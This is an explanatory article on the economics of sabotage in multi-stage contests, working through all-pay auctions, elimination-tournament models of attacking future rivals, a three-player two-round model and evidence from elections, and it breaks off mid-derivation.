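# Attacking future rivals early in multi-stage contests, from tournament theory to AI programmes

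## What is sabotage in a contest, and what changes when there are several stages?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which players spend effort they cannot recover in order to win a prize. Elections, patent races, lawsuits, promotions and wars are all examples. A player can improve its chances by doing better itself or by making a rival do worse, which economists call sabotage. Most research on sabotage deals with rivals who are already competing directly. When a contest has several stages, a player may also have reason for anticipatory sabotage, which means harming a rival before meeting it or before it pulls ahead, because that rival would be the hardest to beat later. Candidates and firms may have a motive for this, and so may states that watch a rival's weapons or artificial intelligence (AI) programme grow. Economists built the formal models with promotions, elections and lobbying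 in mind, so applying the results to AI requires further assumptions.

### What counts as sabotage

Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economics literature, define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's likelihood of winning. They contrast it with productive effort, which improves a player's own performance. Their definition includes raising a rival's costs and denying it resources, whether or not the law forbids them. In the 1890s, for example, John H. Patterson, the owner of the National Cash Register Company, sent men to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. Microsoft employees whose bonuses depended on their rank among colleagues withheld information from one another. Retreating armies burn crops so that the advancing enemy finds no supplies.

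A saboteur also expects a material gain from a better chance at the prize, so someone who harms another player out of spite, or to punish a breach of the rules, is not a saboteur in this sense. Cheating and sabotage only partly overlap. An athlete who takes a banned drug cheats without impairing anyone else's performance, whereas a boxer who puts an irritant on his gloves to blind his opponent both cheats and commits sabotage.

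In the usual notation, player i chooses a productive effort ei and, for each rival j, an amount of sabotage sij. Its expected payoff is its probability of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of its effort and sabotage. It increases sabotage against j until the last unit adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs. If even the first unit costs more than it adds, the player does not sabotage j.

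Theorists differ over what sabotage does to its victim. An earlier overview with the same title, *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013), lists three versions: sabotage can destroy some of the victim's output, lower the value the victim places on winning, or raise the victim's cost per unit of effort. Several of the disagreements below arise because theorists use different versions.

### The all-pay auction

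Many models of contests use the all-pay auction, a very simple game in which each player chooses an effort, or bid, without seeing the others'. The highest bid wins the prize, and every player pays its own bid, including the losers. A player's valuation is what winning is worth to it, and everyone knows everyone's valuation. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, set out all the equilibria of this game and point out that a valuation can also stand for ability. If one player pays twice as much as another for each unit of effort, it behaves the same as a player with ordinary costs and half the valuation. "Stronger" here means "having the higher valuation", whatever the reason for it.

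No pair of fixed bids can be stable. If one player knew the other's bid, it would either top it by a hair or, if the bid were too high to be worth beating, bid nothing, in which case the other would wish it had bid less. So the players have to be unpredictable. Call the stronger player i and the weaker one j, so that Vi is at least Vj. In equilibrium the stronger player picks its bid at random, with equal likelihood, from the range between zero and Vj. The weaker player stays out (bids zero) with probability (Vi − Vj)/Vi and otherwise picks at random from the same range. Three results follow, which Amegashie and Runkel (2005), in *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, take as the building blocks of their model of a longer contest:

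- the stronger player's expected payoff is Vi − Vj;
- the weaker player's expected payoff is zero;
- the stronger player wins with probability 1 − Vj/(2Vi).

Suppose the prize is worth Vi = 10 to the stronger player and Vj = 6 to the weaker. The weaker player bids zero 40% of the time and loses. The other 60% of the time, both bids come from the same range and each player is equally likely to win. The stronger player therefore wins with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which matches the formula. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) gives expected spending as Vj/2 for the stronger player and Vj²/(2Vi) for the weaker, or 3 and 1.8 here. The stronger player's expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4, the gap between the two valuations. The weaker player wins 30% of the time, but its expected payoff is 0.3 × 6 − 1.8 = 0.

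These payoffs give the stronger player more incentive to sabotage. Suppose a player can lower its rival's valuation before the bidding starts, and both can see the result. If the stronger player cuts its rival's valuation from 6 to 5, its own payoff rises from 4 to 5. If the weaker player cuts its rival's from 10 to 7, its expected payoff stays at zero because it is still the weaker of the two. It gains only if it cuts its rival's valuation below 6.

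Adding more players to a contest can have little effect. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, found that weaker contenders stay out when players value the prize unequally. If no two players value it equally, only the two strongest ever bid.

### With one stage, the ablest player is the usual target

A player with two or more opponents can choose whom to sabotage, and the standard result is that the most able player attracts the most sabotage. The idea goes back to Martin Shubik's 1954 work on the "truel", a three-person duel in which the best shot may not be the most likely to survive, because the other two both aim at him. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, applied similar reasoning to organisations and found that more able members suffer more attacks, so the most able may not have the best chance of promotion.

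*Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) explains why stronger rivals attract more sabotage. In its model, at least three contestants, who know one another's abilities, compete for one prize. A contestant's output is what its productive effort yields, minus what its rivals destroy, plus some luck, and the highest output wins. Suppose contestant A faces a strong rival B and a weak rival C. Destroying a little of one rival's output helps A only when A would also have beaten the other. Since A is more likely to beat C than B, attacking B helps more often. The proof needs a condition on how luck is distributed, which most commonly used distributions meet. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the limiting case, in which A is sure that B will outperform everyone else, so sabotaging C does nothing for A's chances.

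Münster's more surprising finding is that sabotage can cancel the advantage of greater ability. Suppose each unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output, a contestant's costs depend on its total sabotage, not on its targets, and everybody sabotages everybody at least a little. Then each of the n contestants wins with probability 1/n. If B were likelier to win than C, A could improve its own chances at no extra cost by moving some of its sabotage from C to B, so in equilibrium all contestants must be equally likely to win.

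To put numbers on one of Münster's examples, suppose two able contestants face a third whose costs of working and sabotaging are both twice theirs. In units where each able contestant produces 12 before any sabotage, the third produces 6 in equilibrium. Each able contestant destroys 6 units of its rivals' output in total and the third destroys 3, or 15 in all. The three end up level, so each able contestant must lose 7 units and the third must lose 1. The able contestants therefore suffer seven times as much sabotage as the third, although they produce only twice as much. All three finish with 5 units and an equal chance of winning.

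In the same example, this levelling is complete only while the third contestant's costs are no more than two and a half times the others'. Beyond that point, nobody attacks the weakest contestant, and the abler ones keep part of their lead. Sabotage narrows the gap in Münster's model but never reverses the order. When levelling is complete, the ablest contestants work harder for the same 1/n chance of winning, so under some cost functions they expect to gain less from the contest than weaker ones do, and might prefer to stay out.

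It is less settled how far the result holds outside this model. In Chen's model, the damage from one rival's sabotage depends on how much the others are already inflicting. Münster notes that chances of winning then no longer even out, and the contestant with the highest expected output does not always draw the most attacks. Attacks depend instead on how good a contestant is at producing relative to sabotage. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) shows that offering several prizes can turn sabotage towards weaker opponents. If contestants mainly want to avoid coming last, it makes sense for them to push down whoever is nearest the bottom. The ablest player is therefore in most danger when the winner takes all, or nearly all, of the prize.

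The number of contestants also matters, because sabotage helps rivals who took no part in it. When A weakens B, C's chances improve as well. In an overview, Amegashie attributes this point to Kai Konrad, who showed that each saboteur benefits less as the field grows. Other things equal, larger fields should therefore see less sabotage.

With only two players, neither can choose whom to attack, so there is no general reason for the abler one to suffer more sabotage. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, studied a two-player contest in which sabotage reduces the victim's output proportionally rather than by a fixed amount. They found that the more productive player does not necessarily face more attacks, and that sabotage can be heavier when the two are close in productivity. Chowdhury and Gürtler report the opposite result from a two-player model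 by Christian Deutscher and colleagues, in which the less able player has less to gain from working and so turns to sabotage. The claim that the strong get attacked is therefore fairly robust with three or more players and one big prize, but with two players it depends on how sabotage works and what each could do with their effort instead.

### What a second stage adds

The simplest contest with several stages is the elimination tournament, in which only the winners of one round enter the next. Sports cups work this way, and so do some careers. *Overconfidence in Elimination Contest* (Chen and Santos-Pinto, 2025) gives the example of managers who compete for senior posts and, if they advance, compete to become chief executive. The seeding determines who meets whom in the first round.

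Pairing players off need not end attacks on the strongest, even though each player has only one opponent in any given round. Münster explained that players care both about getting through the round and about whom they will meet afterwards, so each semi-finalist has a reason to interfere in the other semi-final.

We can calculate this effect in the all-pay auction. For a player with a valuation of 10, a final is worth 4 against an opponent with a valuation of 6, as above, and 8 against an opponent with a valuation of 2. If the stronger opponent has a 75% chance of winning the other semi-final, reaching the final is worth 5 on average. Sabotage that lowers this chance to 50% raises the average to 6. Working harder in its own semi-final would not directly affect who wins the other one. But the player gets the extra value only if it reaches the final itself. A player with a valuation of 2 has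 no such motive for sabotage, because it expects nothing from a final against an opponent with a valuation of either 10 or 6.

In a one-stage contest, a saboteur targets whoever is strongest now. When there are more stages, it can also act before anyone leads, against someone it expects to become a threat. Amegashie and Runkel quote Chen's anecdote about Mario Cuomo, the former governor of New York. For years people considered him a top contender for the US presidency, and in Chen's telling he faded because too many others had seen him as a potential rival. The anecdote cannot show that sabotage was the cause, but it illustrates the behaviour the theory describes, in which people act against someone because of a race that has not begun.

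Three situations fit this description, and they call for different models because the attacker is unsure of different things.

In one kind of multi-stage contest, the future rival is in another bracket. Everyone knows how strong the rival is, but it may lose before meeting the attacker, which would waste the attack. The attacker must also beat its own opponent in the meantime. Amegashie and Runkel model this with a four-player elimination tournament in which a player can help the weaker side in the other semi-final.

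In another kind of multi-stage contest, the same players meet in every round, and nobody has a lead at the start. Chowdhury and Gürtler separate two ways in which a player can come to stand out, by being abler to begin with or by doing better than equals in the early rounds. Over several rounds, the ablest player and the early leader can be different people, which gives saboteurs different targets. A player who expects the leader to be attacked later also has some reason not to take the lead. Early attacks may even fall on an underdog, as Gürtler and Münster (2010) found for a three-player, two-round contest in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*.

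The hardest case to analyse is when the attacker does not know how strong the rival will be. Nearly everything above assumed that the attacker knows this. Münster notes that people who do not work closely together are less likely to know one another well, and so cannot aim their sabotage at the strongest. The assumption matters even in the plain all-pay auction. When two players know each other's valuations and start out equal, making one of them stronger reduces their total spending. Kirkegaard shows that if each player's valuation is private, making one of them slightly stronger increases total spending, however small the uncertainty.

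It also matters who knows how strong the rival is. If the rival knows its own strength and the attacker does not, the rival has a reason to hide it. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a model of this kind by Junichiro Ishida, in which very able players who reveal their ability early suffer more sabotage. Ishida (2012), in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, compares the resulting distortion to the ratchet effect, the tendency of workers to hold back when a good result today means a harder target tomorrow. An attacker therefore cannot take a modest early showing as proof of weakness. If nobody knows the rival's strength because it depends on discoveries or luck still to come, the rival has nothing to hide. But watching it closely does not help the attacker much either, and the attack takes the same resources whether the rival would have become formidable or faded on its own.

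## When does a player attack a rival it has not yet met?

The question is easiest to answer when all players know one another's strength. Amegashie and Runkel made this assumption in a paper that circulated from 2005 and appeared in a journal in 2007. They studied which players would spend effort to keep a strong player out of a later round, and found that the strongest player may be the only one that does. Whether it attacks depends on the seeding, because eliminating a future rival also helps the attacker's current opponent, who might otherwise have faced that rival. The attack is worthwhile only if the attacker gains more from it than this opponent does.

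### Four players, two semi-finals and a final

The players are numbered from strongest to weakest, so V1 > V2 > V3 > V4 > 0. The game has three stages:

- Stage 0: all four players decide, at the same time, how much to spend on sabotage.
- Stage 1: the players meet in two semi-finals.
- Stage 2: the two winners meet in a final for the prize.

Each match is an all-pay auction, so the stronger finalist expects to gain the difference between the two valuations and the weaker expects nothing. *Optimal Seedings in Elimination Tournaments* (Groh, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2008) solves the same tournament without sabotage. Amegashie and Runkel added stage 0 to an early version of that model.

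Both models also include a small payment, k, to each finalist just for reaching the final, and then let k shrink towards zero. Without this payment, some semi-finalists would expect to gain nothing from the final and would bid zero, and the semi-finals would have no equilibrium.

Players here can sabotage a rival only indirectly, by helping the weaker player in the other semi-final. Each unit of help raises the value of winning that semi-final to the recipient by one unit. The help could be a bonus for winning or a subsidy, since lower costs have the same effect as a higher valuation. It ends with the semi-final, so all players have their original valuations in the final.

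Amegashie and Runkel call this sabotage because its purpose is to get rid of the stronger player, and they state that it is equivalent to attacking that player directly. The two are equivalent because a player's chance of winning an all-pay auction depends only on the ratio of the two valuations. If two semi-finalists are level, doubling what the match is worth to one of them raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and so does halving what the match is worth to the other. But the equivalence covers only who wins. Help also gives the semi-finalists more to compete for and leaves the helped player with a profit, whereas a direct attack would do neither.

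The paper models a player helping a rival's opponent, rather than harming the rival directly, because such help is common in practice. In the 2004 US presidential election, some regular Republican donors also gave money to Ralph Nader, an independent candidate who could draw votes away from the Democrat, John Kerry. As Amegashie and Runkel point out, Kerry was already the Republicans' opponent, so the example illustrates the method but not its use against a future rival.

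### The favourite pays for an easier final

Suppose players 1 and 3 meet in one semi-final and players 2 and 4 in the other, and each player's valuation exceeds the next player's by the same amount, x. The solution must be a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain at any stage by changing its own strategy. One finds it by starting with the final and working backwards.

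Let p be the chance that player 4 beats player 2, q the chance that player 3 beats player 1, and e the amount that player 1 spends on helping player 4. Player 1 would gain x from a final against player 2, and 3x from a final against player 4. Player 2 gains x if it meets player 3 and nothing if it meets player 1. Player 3 gains x if it meets player 4 and nothing if it meets player 2. Player 4 gains nothing from a final against anyone. Leaving out the tiny payment k, winning the semi-final is therefore worth:

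- x + 2px to player 1;
- qx to player 2;
- px to player 3;
- e to player 4, all of which comes from player 1.

If player 1 gives no help, player 4's only incentive is k. Player 2 has a slightly stronger incentive because it might meet player 3 in the final. Groh and colleagues show that as k shrinks, player 2 becomes certain to win. Player 3 then has no prospect of an easy final, so it also stops trying. Players 1 and 2 meet in the final, and player 1 expects to gain x.

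Help changes this quickly. Once e is larger than qx, player 4 has more at stake in its semi-final than player 2 does, which makes it the stronger side. The usual formula for the all-pay auction then gives both chances:

- q = px / (2(x + 2px)) = p / (2 + 4p);
- p = 1 − qx / (2e).

The two probabilities depend on each other, because the value of winning one semi-final depends on who is likely to win the other. For e = x/4, the second equation becomes p = 1 − 2q. Substituting the first equation gives p² = 1/2, so player 4 beats player 2 with probability 0.71, and player 3 beats player 1 with probability 0.15.

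Player 1's expected payoff from its semi-final is the final's value to player 1 minus its value to player 3, which is (x + 2px) − px, or x + px. Subtracting e for the help leaves player 1 with x + px − e. The table shows some values calculated from these formulas for x = 1.

| Player 1 spends on help | Player 4's chance of beating player 2 | Player 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
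| 0.125 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The first small amounts of help produce most of the gain, and any help beyond x/4 lowers player 1's payoff. Amegashie and Runkel prove that x/4 is the best choice and that the equilibrium is unique. Player 1's expected payoff rises from x to about 1.46x.

None of the other three players spends anything on sabotage. Player 4 gains nothing from any final, so it does not care whom it would meet there. Player 3 is the weaker side in its semi-final and expects no profit from it, whatever happens in the other semi-final. Player 2 has a motive, because it would like player 3 to knock out player 1. But Amegashie and Runkel point out that a player has to think of winning before it thinks of sabotage, and player 2 would have to spend x/2 on helping player 3 just to have as much at stake in its own semi-final as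 player 4 has. Each further unit would return less than one unit.

### A worked example

Let the valuations be 4, 3, 2 and 1, so that x = 1. The rounded figures below are calculated from the model and do not appear in the paper.

| | Without sabotage | With sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 reaches the final | 1 | 0.85 |
| Player 2 reaches the final | 1 | 0.29 |
| Player 1 wins the prize | 0.625 | 0.68 |
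| Player 2 wins the prize | 0.375 | 0.12 |
| Player 3 wins the prize | 0 | 0.09 |
| Player 4 wins the prize | 0 | 0.10 |
| Productive effort in the semi-finals | 0 | 0.57 |
| Productive effort in the final | 2.63 | 1.18 |
| Total productive effort | 2.63 | 1.76 |
| Spending on sabotage | 0 | 0.25 |

Player 2 loses two-thirds of its chance of winning the prize, but its expected payoff hardly changes because it was already close to zero. Since player 2 gains nothing from a final against player 1, it puts little effort into the semi-final, and spending 0.25 is enough to turn the match against it.

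Without attacking, player 1 is certain to reach the final. If it attacks, it loses its semi-final 15% of the time, because the prospect of meeting player 4 makes player 3 try harder too. Both semi-finals become competitive, but the final becomes much less intense, and total productive effort falls by a third. Amegashie and Runkel prove that total effort falls whenever the gaps between the players are equal.

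About half of player 1's gain comes from winning more often and half from spending less. Its average spending falls from 1.5 without sabotage to 1.28 with it, including the cost of the help. A large enough saving can make it worth attacking a future rival even when the attack lowers the attacker's chance of winning. If the valuations are 10, 9, 8 and 7, the gaps between them and the best amount of sabotage are the same as before. Player 1's expected payoff again rises from 1 to 1.46, but its chance of winning the prize falls from 0.55 to 0.53.

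In the usual single-stage result, the other players gang up on the ablest one. Here nobody attacks the ablest player, player 1, who attacks the runner-up and, in this draw, is better off when the rules allow sabotage. Amegashie and Runkel note that in Chen's one-stage model the ablest player can neither gain from sabotage being allowed nor be the only saboteur. Their result fits poorly with the story about Mario Cuomo that they use to motivate it, since their model has only one attacker, who is stronger than the victim.

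### Why the draw matters

An attack on a player in the other semi-final helps both players in the attacker's own semi-final. If player 4 knocks out player 2, whichever of players 1 and 3 reaches the final has an easier opponent. Player 3 therefore fights harder to reach the final, which offsets part of player 1's gain. Player 1's net gain is the difference between its own benefit and player 3's.

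The next table gives these benefits for each possible seeding. The first two columns of formulas show how much more the final is worth to player 1, and to its semi-final opponent, if the weaker player wins the other semi-final.

| Semi-finals | Benefit to player 1 | Benefit to its opponent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 and 2–4 | V2 − V4 | V3 − V4 | V2 − V3 |
| 1–2 and 3–4 | V3 − V4 | V3 − V4 | 0 |
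| 1–4 and 2–3 | V2 − V3 | 0 | V2 − V3 |

When players 1 and 2 meet in a semi-final, nobody sabotages anyone. With valuations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an even match between players 3 and 4, reaching the final is worth 2.5 to player 1 and 1.5 to player 2. Player 1 therefore expects to gain 1, the difference between the two. If player 1 could ensure that player 4 won the other match, the final would be worth 3 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, so player 1 would still expect to gain 1, minus whatever it spent on helping player 4. Player 2 gains nothing from helping player 4 either, because player 2 is the weaker side in its semi-final. Players 3 and 4 expect no profit from a final against either of the two strongest players, so they do not interfere in the other match.

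The draw that pairs player 1 with player 4 is harder to analyse. Without sabotage, player 1 is practically certain to reach the final, so players 2 and 3 both expect to meet it there and gain nothing. Because they have equally little to gain, each wins their match half the time, and almost any help to one of them would decide it. In the numerical example, player 1 expects 1.5 without sabotage. If it gives player 3 just 0.01 of help, player 3 becomes practically certain to beat player 2, and player 1's expected payoff rises to 1.99. So there is no equilibrium in which everyone abstains from sabotage.

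Player 1 cannot be the only saboteur in equilibrium either. Half of any small amount of sabotage would have the same effect, so player 1 always wants to use less, but never zero. Amegashie and Runkel add that player 2 has more to gain from sabotage in this draw than player 1, since it would rather meet player 4 than player 1 in the final. They show that if an equilibrium without randomised sabotage exists, player 2 or player 3 must be among the attackers, but they could not find such an equilibrium in the general case.

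If players 2 and 3 are equally strong, nobody sabotages anyone under any of the three seedings. In the draw that pairs players 1 and 3, both would gain equally from sabotage of player 2, and player 1 would keep none of the benefit. A favourite attacks a future rival only if that rival is stronger than the opponent it already faces.

Sports organisers mostly use the draw that pairs the strongest player with the weakest. Groh and colleagues show that, without sabotage, this draw gives the favourite its best chance of winning the prize. With valuations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, that chance is 0.69, compared with 0.625 when player 1 is drawn against player 3 and 0.57 when it is drawn against player 2. If player 1 sabotages player 2 in the 1–3 draw, its chance rises to 0.68, nearly as high as in the best draw. Sabotage can therefore partly substitute for favourable seeding, and a favourite with influence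 over the draw would have less need to attack anyone.

### Evidence that others share the benefit

The idea that a saboteur's other rivals benefit from its attacks is the same free-rider problem Konrad identified in single-stage contests. Researchers can check whether this happens outside the models by studying elections with several candidates, but only for attacks on current opponents.

*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) reports an experiment in the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town in southern Italy. The incumbent faced two main challengers. The researchers randomly divided the town's 55 precincts into three groups. Volunteers for one challenger canvassed the first group with a positive message and the second with an attack on the incumbent, and left the third alone. The attack raised the vote share of the other challenger,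 who had no part in it, by 3.7 percentage points, or about 13% of that candidate's average share. In a second experiment, with an invented election and video advertisements, the uninvolved candidate gained 17.1 points.

These results support the claim that bystanders benefit, but they benefit partly through a backlash against the attacker, which the model leaves out. In the invented election, the attack hardly hurt the incumbent. It mostly hurt the attacker, whom respondents came to see as less cooperative and more extreme, and the idle candidate gained the votes the attacker lost. If attackers in real contests also damage their own standing, they have even less reason to attack than if they only had to share the benefits with bystanders.

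Candidates seem to attack less when other rivals would share the benefit. In *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016) studied American primary elections and found that races with two candidates were more than twice as likely to feature a negative advertisement as races with more. Advertising became less negative as the number of candidates rose. Free-riding predicts this pattern, because nobody else can benefit from an attack when there are only two candidates. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for differences between races, candidates and advertisements, though they did not assign the number of candidates at random.

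Neither study involves a rival in another bracket. In a tournament, the attacker's current opponent is the free-rider who matters. How much that opponent fears the same future rival matters more than the number of players elsewhere.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Amegashie and Runkel's proof that player 1 attacks covers only the limiting case in which k is close to zero, so that losing the final is worth almost nothing. This assumption is easy to miss but may be the most important one. Suppose instead that each finalist receives 0.5 for reaching the final, and keep the valuations at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Player 4 then has reason to compete even without help, and beats player 2 in 36% of their matches. Player 2 also has good reason to compete. By a calculation from the model, each unit of help would now raise player 4's chance by at most about 0.7, while player 1 would need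 an increase of 1 per unit to cover the cost, so it spends nothing. Player 1 no longer has a reason to sabotage once the payment to finalists passes roughly 0.3, which is about 8% of what the prize is worth to it. The finding that nobody attacks when players 1 and 2 meet in a semi-final holds for any k.

Sabotage takes little effort in the original model because the final is an all-pay auction, from which player 2, as the weaker finalist, expects no profit. In contests with more luck, a weaker finalist can usually expect some profit, so player 2 would defend its place in the final harder and player 1 would have to exert more effort to dislodge it. The attack might still be worthwhile, but the x/4 figure cannot be assumed to hold in other settings.

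The proof also requires V1 − V2 to be at least as large as V2 − V3, so the favourite must lead the runner-up by at least as much as the runner-up leads the third player. Under this condition, player 3 remains weaker than player 1 however much player 2 helps it, so player 3 never has a reason to sabotage anyone. If two strong players were close together and far ahead of the rest, help from player 2 might make player 3 a serious threat to player 1, and each of the top two could have reason to undermine the other. Amegashie and Runkel leave this case open and describe it as fairly challenging, so the theorem does not cover close races between two leaders, where one might most expect sabotage.

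In this model, a more dominant player has a stronger motive to attack the runner-up. With valuations of 6, 3, 2 and 1, player 1 spends only about 0.19, player 4 beats player 2 in 77% of their matches, and player 1's expected payoff rises from 3 to 3.59. Player 1 gains more than in the first example and spends less. Player 3 is less likely to upset such a strong favourite, so player 2 has even less hope of an easy final and less reason to fight for it.

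The case for helping a weak player does not depend heavily on the assumption that the effect of sabotage lasts for only one round. Suppose that the help of 0.25 in the first example permanently raised player 4's valuation in the final from 1 to 1.25. Player 1 would gain less from meeting player 4, but player 3 would lose the same amount, so player 1's lead over player 3 would not shrink. Player 1's expected payoff would be slightly higher, at 1.51. The lasting effect would become a serious problem only if the help were large enough to make player 4 a dangerous finalist.

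Lasting harm from a direct attack would strengthen the motive further. If the attack failed to keep player 2 out of the final but lowered its valuation there from 3 to 2.5, player 1 would gain 1.5 from that match instead of 1. Player 3 would still gain nothing from a final against player 2, so only player 1 would receive this part of the benefit.

The model rules out direct attacks, as if their cost were infinite. Amegashie and Runkel defend the focus on helping a rival's current opponent partly by arguing that people frown on a politician who spreads damaging information about a rival but do not object to one who praises that rival's opponent. Players in the model also cannot sabotage their own current opponent, which would compete for the same resources.

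Klunover (2020), in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, makes the opposite assumption. Four players who value the prize equally compete in an elimination tournament, and they can sabotage only their current opponent. Two "hawks" are willing to do so, and two "doves" refuse on principle. Each hawk meets a dove in the semi-finals. Under certain conditions, the doves are more likely to win the tournament. In one example with a prize of 80, one of the doves wins with probability 0.534.

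Sabotage does not improve a finalist's odds, because a dove who faces a hawk works harder to make up for the damage and each has an even chance of winning. The hawk still bears the cost of its sabotage, so its expected profit is smaller than a dove's would be against the same opponent. In the example, reaching the final is worth about 19 to a dove and 18.4 to a hawk. The doves therefore try harder in the first round and get through more often. Klunover assumes equal valuations and a good deal of luck in each match, so the two models are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the ability to sabotage can be a handicap when everyone uses it on their current opponent, and an advantage when a favourite can use it to choose its next one.

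Nobody can retaliate in Amegashie and Runkel's model, because all sabotage happens at the start and a player who loses its semi-final has no further moves. Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey describes laboratory experiments in which victims retaliated when they could, and the threat of retaliation deterred sabotage. The threat works only if the victim knows who was responsible and the two meet again. Indirect sabotage may make responsibility harder to establish, since a gift to a third party is easier to explain away than an attack. Many rivals outside sport do meet again. But retaliation can also be destabilising. The survey describes another experiment in which players could retaliate against retaliation, which might lead to escalating destruction.

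Finally, the players have to look ahead and understand what they see. Results from college basketball tournaments in the United States are consistent with the first of these assumptions, but they would look much the same if no team ever thought about its next opponent. Groh and colleagues examined regional tournaments from 1979 to 2003 and found that the top-ranked remaining team won 22 out of 25 when it met the weakest of the last four in its semi-final, 17 out of 25 when it met the third strongest, and 9 out of 14 when it met the second strongest. Their model predicts this order. However, they also cite earlier work by Horen and Riezman, who found that meeting the weakest team in the semi-final is best for the favourite even if every team has a fixed chance of beating every other.

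More direct evidence comes from *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024), which reports that the more able contestant is less likely to win its current match when stronger opponents are waiting in later stages. We would expect this if players care about whom they will meet next, although anecdotes suggest that many professionals try to think only about the current match. Players must care about future opponents to attack them early, but caring does not mean they will use effort or resources to change who those opponents are.

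Knowing a future opponent's strength is a more demanding requirement. Player 1 knows whom to help because it is sure that player 2 is stronger than player 4, and it knows how much to help because it knows all four valuations. It is unsure only of who will win each match. A player unsure which of the two was stronger might help the more dangerous one reach the final.

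## Who is attacked early when the same players meet in every round?

An elimination tournament keeps most rivals apart until late. In many other contests, the same players face one another from start to finish, like colleagues competing for a single promotion. Everyone can see who is ahead and can attack anyone at any point. Gürtler and Münster showed that this changes who gets attacked. Near the end, players attack a rival who is slightly ahead. Players who foresee this may refuse to take an early lead, and two front-runners may both attack a rival who is slightly behind.

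### Three players and two rounds

In their model, three players compete for one prize, worth V to each of them. In each of two rounds, a player can move one step forward at no cost, push one rival one step back at a cost of k, or do both. It cannot attack more than one rival per round. The players choose at the same time, and everyone sees the positions after the first round. Whoever is furthest ahead after the second round wins, with equal chances for players tied for first.

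Work is free in this model, so a player would avoid it only because of what its rivals would do next. Gürtler and Münster assume that the cost of sabotage, k, is less than 1/18 of the prize, V. The figures below are calculated from their formulas with a prize of 36 and a sabotage cost of 1.

As with the elimination tournament, the solution starts from the last round. Everyone works in that round, because an extra step can only help. Their only remaining choice is whom to attack, which depends on the positions of the three players, A, B and C.

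| Positions of A, B, C before the last round | Attacks in the last round | Expected payoffs of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Each player attacks a different rival | 11, 11, 11 |
| 1, 1, 0 | A and B attack each other; C attacks one of them at random | 8, 8, 17 |
| 2, 2, 0 | A and B attack each other | 17, 17, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | B and C attack A | 0, 17, 17 |
| 2, 1, 0 | A attacks B; B and C attack A | 11, 11, 11 |
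| 3, 2, 0 | A usually attacks B; B occasionally attacks A | 35, 0, 0 |
| 2, 0, 0 | B and C attack A; A attacks one of them at random | 17, 8, 8 |
| 3, 0, 0 | None | 36, 0, 0 |

A's worst position in the table is a one-step lead over two tied rivals. All three players move forward, which takes A to 2 and the others to 1, and then both rivals push A back to 0. A always loses, and B and C each win half the time. If A leads by two steps, the same two attacks only bring it level with its rivals. A can also push one of them back, so it wins half the time. If A leads by three steps, it always wins.

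When A leads by two steps, B and C have to attack together, because a single attack would still leave A in front. If each expected the other to do nothing, neither would attack. Gürtler and Münster mention this outcome in a footnote but set it aside because both would do better by attacking together.

When C is one step behind two tied leaders, it wins half the time and each leader wins only a quarter of the time. The leaders push each other back, which brings all three level, and C then pushes one of them further back. A player two steps behind doesn't get this advantage, because it cannot catch both leaders even after they have attacked each other.

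### Why nobody wants a small lead

Suppose that all three players start level. Gürtler and Münster show that there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which nobody works or attacks in the first round. The players enter the last round level, and each expects a payoff of 11. A player that considered doing something else in the first round would have three options:

- If it worked, it would lead by one step, both rivals would attack it, and its payoff would be 0.
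- If it attacked one rival without working, it would share the lead with the other. Its payoff would be 8 minus the cost of the first attack, or 7.
- If it did both, the players would be one step apart. Its payoff would be 11 minus the cost of the first attack, or 10.

Standing still is therefore best, even though moving forward costs nothing. If sabotage were impossible, all three players would work in both rounds and expect 12 each, so they lose very little, but an employer who cares about output loses a great deal. The players would produce six steps in total without sabotage. In this equilibrium they produce only three, all in the last round, and their three attacks destroy all three steps. Half of the lost output is work that nobody did, which would not show up in a count of acts of sabotage.

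### Why front-runners attack the player just behind them

Now suppose that A and B start one step ahead of C. If everyone worked in the first round instead of attacking, C would enter the last round still one step behind. That is the best position, with an expected payoff of 17, compared with 8 each for A and B. If A or B pushed C back in the first round, C would be two steps behind and would expect nothing, while A and B would expect 17 each. An attack that costs 1 therefore gains the attacker 9. A and B attack C because it would be the hardest to beat in the last round, even though it starts behind and is no better than they are at working or sabotage.

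The attack helps both front-runners, so each would prefer that the other make it. If only one front-runner attacks, C can undo the damage by attacking either of them in the same round. The three players are then one step apart, and C expects 11 from the last round. If both front-runners attack, C is three steps behind and cannot recover. A second attack therefore protects the front-runners against an attack by C, but it is worth making only if C is likely to attack, and C has reason to attack only if it expects a single attacker.

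No set of fixed choices is stable in this situation, so the players randomise. All three work in the first round. Each front-runner attacks C with probability x, and C attacks each front-runner with probability y:

- x = 1/2 + √(1/4 − k / (2(V/3 − k)));
- y = (k − (V/4)(1 − x)) / ((V/3 + k)(2x − 1)).

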